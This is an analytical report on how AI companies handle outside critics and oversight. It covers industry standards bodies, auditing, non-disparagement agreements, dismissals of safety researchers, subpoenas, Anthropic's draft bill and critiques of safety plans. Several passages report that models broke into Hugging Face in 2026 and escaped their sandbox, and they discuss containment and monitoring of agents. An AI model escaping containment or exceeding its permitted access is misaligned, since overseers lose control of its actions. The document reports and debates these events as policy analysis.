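AI companies also consult each other. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that supports independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning from one member has ever changed another's plans. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025.

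Competition law makes companies cautious about going further. A regulator might treat an agreement between rivals to pause together as a cartel restricting output, and Felstead argues that this risk alone can deter useful cooperation. When OpenAI scrapped a planned release over safety concerns in autumn 2026, thezvi wanted Anthropic to hold back its next large models in response, but legal concerns kept thezvi from asking for an official announcement or commitment.

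The companies now want a more formal body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one that would test frontier models up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes it as a copy of FINRA, the private organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most board seats. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, while Amodei preferred a federal agency.

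OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Before the month ended, the government had dropped out of the plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers are unspecified.

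李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on a Chinese financial news site, that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The body would write rules for testing and incident reports and accredit independent auditors. It probably wouldn't cover Meta or many developers of open models at first, and some people in the industry fear it will shut competitors out of standard-setting. One person who had worked on Forum matters doubted it would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation in response to public worry.

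A rival's staff are outsiders, since the developer doesn't employ them, and they are unusually good reviewers of technical work. They have the computing power to repeat large experiments, which few independent groups have, and a motive to find a competitor's mistakes. But they are poor judges of how fast the industry should move or how much risk it should accept, because their employers profit from the same answers as the developer. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure a company's risk relative to its competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others have an excuse to follow. Rivals should therefore review each other's tests and incidents, but their approval of each other's strategies is weak evidence that those strategies are sound.

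The plan to accredit auditors is the most worrying part, because AI companies would be founding the organisation that decides who is qualified to audit them. Brundage and colleagues want a government to have the final say on such a body's standards, and they want many of its board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Too much government control would also be a problem. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. Hassabis's original design, with its independent majority, was better than what the three companies reportedly plan to build.

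### When the company picks its critics

Advocates of openness complain that a company that consults in confidence can choose people who share its assumptions and want to be invited back. Kokotajlo objected to secret development because a few dozen people would decide whether a system was safe, and adding half a dozen auditors barely changes that number.

Someone other than the company could choose the experts. Anthropic's trustees can already approve its external reviewers, though the trustees are part of the company's own governance. Laws could go further. Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, while federal audit proposals have yet to pass. In Australia, a parliamentary committee has recommended independent audits and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry*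 (2026).

As for the small number of reviewers, expertise and access can partly make up for it. In the earlier illustrative calculation, twenty insiders with a 5% chance each of finding a given flaw missed 36% of flaws. Here is what happens when others join them:

| Who joins the twenty insiders | Share of flaws that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| 5 auditors with full access and the same 5% chance | 28% |
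| 5 specialists with full access and a 20% chance each | 12% |
| 200 outsiders without internal data | 11% |
| The 5 specialists and the 200 outsiders | 4% |

Five good specialists who can see everything do about as well as 200 outsiders who can't, and a company that uses both does much better than with either alone. But if the specialists think so alike that they count as one person, they and the insiders together miss 29%. A company should therefore choose reviewers who disagree with each other, including some who disagree with the company.

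Confidential review still doesn't give the public a say, however good the reviewers are, so it can't answer the argument from legitimacy.

### Whether more reviewers mean more leaks

Advocates of privacy object from the other side that every additional person who knows a secret might leak it. This matters more when few people already know. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a secret in a given year. If 200 employees know it, adding six auditors raises the chance of a leak from 18.1% to 18.6%. If only twelve employees know it, adding six auditors raises the chance by half, from 1.2% to 1.8%. Auditors who work for several rivals could also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

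Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, each can be shown only part of the material, and contracts can make them liable for leaks. Before a merger, companies often give their most sensitive files to a "clean team" whose members stay out of decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Software may eventually help too. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps both the model and the evaluator's tests confidential, but only on small models not used in products.

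These precautions matter most for audits that examine a model's code and training. Experts on strategy often need less access. Someone judging whether a company's stopping rules are sensible needs the rules, the test results and a frank account of what worries the staff, but rarely the weights or the training code.

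## The argument for pressure instead of dialogue, and how companies have treated critics

Experts who advise a company in confidence can't make it listen, so some critics think advising is mostly wasted effort. They expect companies to follow advice when it requires little sacrifice and ignore it when it requires a lot. They would rather work on laws, journalism and public criticism, which make bad conduct more damaging to the company.

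### AI companies as ordinary corporations

On this view, outsiders should treat an AI company much as they would an oil company, whatever its founders intended. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only large investors and technology companies can pay for it, and they want a return. A developer that gave up too much profit for safety would lose its funding and fall behind, so even sincere founders must act like everyone else or lose their influence.

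The usual evidence is that OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman in November 2023 but couldn't keep him out. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). A safety framework gives outsiders even less to rely on, because the leaders who wrote it can change it.

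People who hold this view accept that safety is often profitable. Customers want models that follow instructions, so companies have good reason to welcome technical help. But companies have much less reason to welcome anyone who could stop a release. OpenAI's consultation over gpt-oss fits this pattern, because it was only about how to run a test.

Dialogue can do harm if it makes a company look more accountable than it is. A legislator who hears that a company already consults ethicists and outside testers may see less need for a law. Companies also recruit policy staff from safety nonprofits. In most other industries, people would call these employees lobbyists and discount what they say, but in AI safety their former colleagues often treat them as impartial advisers.

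Critics also have personal reasons to soften their criticism. Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in a company's safety plan, and publishing it would be worth $1 million to the public. If publishing carries a 10% chance of losing a job worth an extra $500,000, the researcher bears an expected cost of $50,000 and gets almost none of the benefit. Many people enter AI safety hoping to work at a frontier company, so much of the harshest criticism comes from people who no longer hope to. The effect is hard to measure: for example, someone who publicly rated the companies' safety practices reported very positive feedback from senior people in the field, but admitted that those who disliked the ratings might have kept quiet.

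### Where critics get their leverage

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued in autumn 2026 that many more people should be holding AI companies to account. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes quit, journalists to uncover what the companies hide, and well-informed people to explain what is wrong with it. He argues that events are moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for legislation.

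Wiblin thinks this work has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are afraid their staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

This theory differs from the one about ordinary corporations, because an oil company doesn't depend as heavily on a few hundred people who could work for a rival next month. One weakness is that employees with valuable shares don't always push for caution, and those who do may leave. In 2023, staff opinion at OpenAI brought back the chief executive and defeated the board. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI as of May 2024. Each resignation draws attention to the company's conduct but also leaves one fewer employee to object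 to later decisions.

### The case for staying in conversation

Outsiders who only attack a company know less about it than those who talk with it. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI cooperated, and an OpenAI employee served as METR's main technical contact. A campaign group with no such contact would have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to announce.

Amodei also argues that a company can improve other companies by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy published safety techniques and compete for people who care about responsible practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei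 and Wiblin both think the labour market influences AI companies, though they disagree about a good deal else.

He also answers the claim that profit always wins. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is real evidence against the strict version of the profit argument, but weaker evidence against a looser version, since a company might also delay a model to avoid lawsuits or protect a reputation that helps it recruit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), accepts that Anthropic's choices involved sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

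Advocates of dialogue also worry that pressure falls hardest on the companies that disclose or propose the most, because they give critics more to attack. Critics can reduce this problem by acknowledging what those companies do well.

### Agreements that stopped former staff from criticising

In the spring of 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Kokotajlo resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company.

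The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

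OpenAI dropped the terms within six days of their exposure, though Kokotajlo's refusal to sign hadn't led it to do so. Staff opinion probably helped, since current employees had just learned that their own equity was at risk. The change was also easy for OpenAI because it didn't delay a product or reveal a secret. But it had lasting effects, because several of the people it freed to speak have been among the company's best-informed critics.

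Anthropic had similar terms, though it didn't tie them to equity. In the summer of 2024, after a public accusation on an internet forum, one of its co-founders said the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had begun removing them on 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's retreat. It said it would not enforce the old clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. It also said that signatories were free to disclose that they had signed, and that some agreements had been unclear about this. Some former employees later disputed that the agreements were unclear, saying they had explicitly required secrecy. The timing suggests that Anthropic changed its contracts because of the OpenAI scandal, before most people knew it had used similar clauses.

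### The 2024 staff letter and the dismissals of 2026

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter. They argued that the companies hold important information about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also said ordinary whistleblower law didn't protect them, because it covers illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about involved conduct that was still legal.

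Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* describes four promises the signatories wanted from companies. First, companies would not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism about risk. Second, they would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. Third, they would support a culture of open criticism. Fourth, they would not retaliate against staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Until a proper anonymous channel existed, the signatories wanted to remain free to go directly to the public.

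OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline, office hours with leaders and a safety committee led by board members. It also stressed the need to keep its technology confidential. The signatories had asked for a channel to people outside the company, but the hotline led to OpenAI's own people.

California later enacted part of what they wanted. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety policies, report incidents and follow whistleblower rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The law protects staff who work on severe risks when they report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't extend that protection to employees who talk to a journalist or an outside research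 group.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added, "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* also quotes Wang warning that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

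OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI didn't say what the breach was. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wiblin cites later Wall Street Journal reporting that traced the dismissals to a leak investigation.

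In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI denied that his internal complaints about security had led to his dismissal.

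Nobody outside the company can tell who is right about either case. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but an employee who can't find out what the rule was, or what broke it, will talk to outsiders less to be safe. OpenAI could fix much of this without discussing any individual by publishing what staff may share with an outside safety organisation and who can approve sharing anything else.

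Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. In its reply to the three researchers, OpenAI had promised to announce such contracts within weeks. It had already committed to outside assessors before the dispute, so the letter probably didn't produce the contracts, though it may have made that commitment harder to break.

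### Legal protection for people who test models

Outsiders who test a public model without permission risk losing their accounts or, in principle, being sued. Most companies' terms of use forbid trying to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, even if the researcher is doing it to report the weakness.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against people who tested their models in good faith and disclosed the flaws responsibly, and not to suspend those people's accounts. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and journalists backed the idea in an open letter. Companies already made similar promises to people who looked for ordinary security holes, but those promises often didn't cover research on how a model behaves, such as tests for bias or dangerous advice. Some companies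 ran researcher access programmes, but they chose who got in and could favour researchers unlikely to embarrass them.

OpenAI widened its protection to include some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. This is the best example here of argument alone changing a company's conduct. It also fits the prediction about profit, because free testing helps a company find flaws without giving the tester power over a release.

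In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting this kind of research from the rules on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. That left researchers relying on promises that each company had written and could withdraw.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

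One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small advocacy group that was campaigning for SB 53. The deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI for, among other things, his private messages about the bill. Calvin refused to hand over the messages and made the episode public on 10 October, after the bill had become law. NBC News found that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute and Ekō.

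OpenAI had a legal reason for asking. Elon Musk was suing it over its plan to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief that supported part of Musk's case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Companies in litigation routinely demand documents from third parties, and a rival's secret funding of a company's critics would be relevant to the case.

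That explanation fits the questions about Musk's money much better than the requests for messages about a state safety bill. Another recipient, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for records of everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees. Even if OpenAI only wanted to learn about Musk, such a demand gives sources a reason to stop talking to the group. Answering a subpoena also takes lawyers, and their fees are a much greater burden for a group with a handful of staff than for OpenAI.

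Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that saying so was possibly a risk to his career. OpenAI kept defending the subpoenas and made no visible concession to the publicity or to dissent among staff, perhaps because backing down might have weakened its position in a lawsuit that threatened its whole corporate plan. The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, and the publicity made Encode far better known.

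### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had a better record with safety campaigners. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the company was lobbying Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. That September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on the grounds that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

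On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

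Wiblin adds that a stop order would expire after 45 days, and that the government would then have to prove its whole case again. States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to independent evaluation, which would undo most of SB 53. Another clause seemed meant to stop states from halting a dangerous model themselves, though the drafters had failed to connect it to the part that overrides state law.

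Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He and Soares both argued that the draft would make it even harder for a court to block a dangerous model. Alex Bores, a New York politician who sponsored the state's AI safety law, asked how anyone could have watched the Hugging Face incident and still think a proposal from June was enough. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He suspected that Anthropic was more afraid of a government using rules against it than of a government unable to use them against anyone.

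Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that Anthropic had long justified building frontier models partly by saying that a leading company gains influence in Washington and can use it to argue for strong rules. That justification fails, Hashim argues, if the company uses its influence to ask for weak ones. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

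Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He thought it had better terms on auditors' access to information than its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, but was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write new safety rules. He could see why someone who cared about safety but didn't trust the president to use those powers fairly might limit them. Anthropic had grounds for distrust, since the Pentagon had banned it in February and the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

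Wiblin accepts that motive but disagrees with the remedy. He argues that if Anthropic fears one hostile administration, it should want more people to be able to ask for a stop, such as state attorneys general, who could petition the same court. This seems right, because the change would keep the judge as a safeguard against abuse, and a friendly or inattentive Commerce Secretary could no longer leave a dangerous model running by doing nothing.

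Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered over the following days. He said the draft turned Anthropic's June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| Complaint | Anthropic's answer |
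|---|---|
| The draft overrides too much state law | It will rewrite this part, to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a company can shut down a model |
| The government could hardly ever block a model | Courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power |
| The harm thresholds are too high | They come from California law, and it is probably time to look at them again |
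| The draft ignores the summer's incidents | It lets a court halt a model's internal use and requires companies to report escapes, and stricter proposals are coming |
| Companies could shop around for lenient evaluators | Anthropic is still working on ways to prevent this |

Mowshowitz welcomed the power to halt internal use but thought Cimino had missed the main objection. Cimino had compared an emergency order to those for workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that losing control of an AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in fell far short of the thresholds for harm.

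By 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers that its bill's wording on state law was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day Amodei replied to Calvin, who had listed nine complaints about Anthropic. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled three of them better, including the bill, and defended the company on the rest. He thanked Calvin for the scrutiny and called strong resistance to corporate power "a healthy feature of a free society".

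The 30 November essay by Anthropic's CEO went further than Cimino had. It asks for federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to adopt stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the CEO's warning that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, responded that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

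The leak clearly started this. Anthropic had promoted its framework in public for months without changing its position on state law, and it promised a rewrite four days after Politico published the draft. The critics' arguments then shaped the response, since the changes follow their specific objections. Staff opinion may also have played a part, because Wiblin and Mowshowitz both appealed directly to employees, but there is no public evidence of how the staff reacted. Between the leak and the essay, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which made a weak federal bill much less likely to pass, and Anthropic may simply have adjusted to that. The wording of its next draft, especially on whether a state can halt a model, will be better evidence than the essay.

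Anthropic privately asked legislators to comment on an unfinished plan, but it didn't ask the people most likely to object. If it had sent the draft to Calvin and Bullock in September, it would have heard most of the same complaints without the scandal.

### Hiring and funding critics

Companies also treat critics well, sometimes by hiring them. In July 2025 Korbak, then at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a paper urging developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Both later joined OpenAI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written at length about the danger of AI seeking power, joined Anthropic in late 2025. He said publicly that he thought the kind of technology it was building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that he hoped to help from the inside.

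A critic who takes such a job gains information and colleagues to persuade, but loses much of the freedom to publish. That can be worthwhile, because Wiblin's kind of pressure depends on employees who will recognise a bad decision and object to it, and hiring critics brings in such people. But the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, as Korbak and Balesni found, and if most of the field's experienced people join the companies, fewer are left to judge those companies from outside.

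Grants and fellowships create a milder version of the same problem. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling superhuman AI. Five months later it shut down the team behind them, and Transformer found that only three of the ten researchers and other substantive contributors credited on the announcement still worked at OpenAI. Researchers who plan years of work around one company's money are exposed to such changes even if nobody asks them to keep quiet.

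In December 2024, Anthropic began a six-month fellowship that gave outside researchers a stipend, computing power and mentors from its staff. Anthropic later reported that more than 40% of the first group had joined the company full time. The fellowship is a good way to train safety researchers, but it also means that fellows do their first serious work in the field while hoping for a job at a company they might otherwise criticise.

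None of this shows that the money changes what people conclude, and refusing it would leave some useful research undone. Funders could make researchers less dependent on them by committing several years of support in advance and letting an independent body choose the recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's members set up a pooled fund in 2023. A researcher paid from such a fund can criticise one member company fairly safely, but would have more to lose by arguing that the whole industry should stop.

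## Does published criticism change a company's safety plan?

Critics who stay independent can still respond to what the companies publish. Since 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic have published several documents about their safety strategies, and outsiders have answered in detail. For some of these, outsiders can compare drafts, replies and later versions. Critics have often changed the wording of a plan, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what a company intended to do.

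That might mean the companies don't listen, or that the critics were wrong or asked for something the people reading their comments had no power to grant.

### OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan

In August 2022 OpenAI published the alignment plan that MIRI's staff later praised and disputed. OpenAI planned to train AI systems on human feedback, train other systems to help people judge AI outputs (for instance by pointing out flaws), and eventually have AI do alignment research itself. The company hoped to build systems somewhat better than people at alignment research, which could then work out how to align their successors. It didn't expect to find a method that would work on AI of any intelligence.

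One person who took up MIRI's challenge spent about a week on it and listed six things that would have to go right:

1. OpenAI builds AI assistants that are useful for alignment research.
2. It uses them mainly for that, and slows its work on capabilities when necessary.
3. It can tell whether the assistants' proposals are any good.
4. It can tell when it is safe to build stronger assistants.
5. It uses the resulting system to end the period of acute danger before somebody else builds a misaligned one.
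6. It has some way to work out what future people want the AI to help bring about.

This critic thought OpenAI had dealt adequately with only the first. It had said too little about the second, given an unclear answer to the third, and not addressed the other three.

The second step is a problem because an assistant that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. The critic estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. An assistant that tripled everyone's output would make the two groups as productive as 300 and 90 researchers, so alignment research would go faster but would have to keep up with faster capabilities research.

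Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told readers of MIRI's challenge that he would be very excited to see more critiques. He linked to a longer post on why he was optimistic, and predicted that it wouldn't persuade most of them. He accepted that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. He also argued that AI assistants might help alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment researchers are still looking for their basic concepts, and an AI that helped find those would be less useful to people building stronger models.

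This still didn't explain when OpenAI would slow down. One reader suggested that the gap existed because the alignment team couldn't stop the industry from building research assistants, so its choice may have been to use them or get left behind. If so, the critics were asking a research team for decisions that only OpenAI's leaders could make.

The reader who had listed 13 points in two hours made a request that was easier to grant, which was that OpenAI publish its assumptions as testable predictions, check them, and have a procedure for changing course if they failed. The discussion also improved the criticism, whether or not it changed the plan. When somebody found a mistake in one of the 13 points, the reader admitted it. The corrected version depended on two things OpenAI could try to estimate: how much more the assistants would speed up alignment than capabilities, and how well the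 company could keep them away from capabilities research.

OpenAI kept the plan's main idea and expanded it. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team's first aim was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Ten months later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". This resembles the failure that the week-long critique had predicted at the second step, although it happened before OpenAI had the assistants.

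### The draft that Altman showed to Soares

Altman showed Soares a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond" before publishing the essay in February 2023. Soares later published his comments beside the draft and final wording, leaving out some draft passages at Altman's request. Outsiders rarely see this much of how a company's leader responds to a critic.

| Altman's draft | Soares's comment | The published essay |
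|---|---|---|
| Releasing weaker systems first would "avoid" having only one chance to get AGI right | It won't help with the one-chance problems he expects | It would "minimize" such situations |
| OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the risks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits | Too vague | It would change its plans "around continuous deployment" |
| Safety and capabilities often have to advance together | Capabilities are already far ahead | Adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase |
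| AGI should amplify "human will" | It should amplify the best parts of humanity | AGI should amplify "humanity" |
| A passage referring to the 2022 alignment plan | The plan basically fails unless the early systems are already very aligned | Altman deleted the passage |
| Major decisions should involve public consultation | He shares some of the sentiment but wants a detailed proposal | Unchanged |

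Soares thought Altman had cut and rephrased sentences so that people with a wider range of views could accept them, without changing his position much on the important disagreements. The edits mostly support this. The new sentence about the ratio is the most likely to be a real concession, but Altman set no target for the ratio. Soares may not have prompted the addition, since Altman also thanked other readers of the drafts, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

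Two of the other edits mattered less than they might seem to. Soares asked Altman to spell out what changing OpenAI's plans would mean, and Altman limited the promise to how the company releases models. Altman also removed the essay's reference to the 2022 plan, but OpenAI didn't abandon that plan, since it announced the superalignment team five months later.

Soares partly blamed himself. He had hoped to start a back-and-forth, but he had mixed his objections with so much praise that they may have looked minor. He therefore published blunter versions, writing for example that OpenAI seemed on track "to get everyone killed". A company could prevent this misunderstanding by asking each reviewer which objections matter most and answering those in writing. OpenAI did answer its reviewers' recommendations when it consulted them about gpt-oss in 2025.

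Altman did not change the sentence that matters most for consultation. He wrote that there should be "public consultation for major decisions", but did not define a major decision or explain how the public would take part. More than three years later, OpenAI made its main decisions about Astra without any such consultation. If Altman had given those details in 2023, people could have held the company to them.

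Someone can want a company to publish its plan without wanting the public to vote on it, and Soares wasn't asking for more public control. He thought it important that the will of all humans shape the long-term future, but wrote that using "design-by-committee" to prevent the destruction of the world sounded like a bad idea.

### OpenAI's 2025 request for feedback

In 2025 OpenAI published a web page called "How we think about safety and alignment", which ended by asking people who disagreed for feedback. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's opinion and not the institute's, welcomed both the page and the request.

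The author found OpenAI's view of the future confusing. OpenAI said it now expected AGI to arrive through "continuous" progress, which made it optimistic about learning by trial and error. But it also expected that within a few years AI would start to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, and being able to predict a change that large doesn't make it safe.

The author also complained that the page left out difficulties OpenAI had acknowledged before. The page's example of a safety method that improves as models do was OpenAI's 2022 finding that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in AI-written summaries. But in 2023 OpenAI had announced that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". The page also proposed monitoring, secure containment and fail-safes to control autonomous agents, though Altman had written in 2015 that he wasn't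 very optimistic about similar measures, except against accidental errors.

The MIRI author objected most to how OpenAI handled the burden of proof. OpenAI still hoped that AI would solve alignment, but admitted that this was "not yet proven". The author argued that a company which thinks its product could cause human extinction must show that it won't, and that critics shouldn't have to prove the danger. In 2022 Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, had accepted nearly the same rule for each new system, so the author was partly asking OpenAI to return to that position.

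The models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 got out of their sandbox without being superintelligent, which supported the point about containment. OpenAI later disconnected its frontier training from the live internet and introduced safety cases, which put more of the burden of proof on the company. That is partly what MIRI's author wanted, but the break-in explains the timing much better than an essay from the year before. OpenAI could write a good safety case for each model and still have no good argument that AI will eventually solve alignment.

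### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in some specified way, Anthropic would not train or deploy it without adequate safeguards. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models.

Anthropic loosened parts of this policy in 2025. In March, according to the policy's changelog, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May it stopped requiring its third-level security to withstand sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It activated the third level later that month. Anthropic argued that misuse at this level was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from theft by a few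 employees. Some outsiders saw a pattern, as the title of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) suggests, though that essay also credited the company with mostly avoiding scandal.

The biggest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, in which Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its leading competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely situation.

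Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

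Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) cites a simpler explanation from an executive, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

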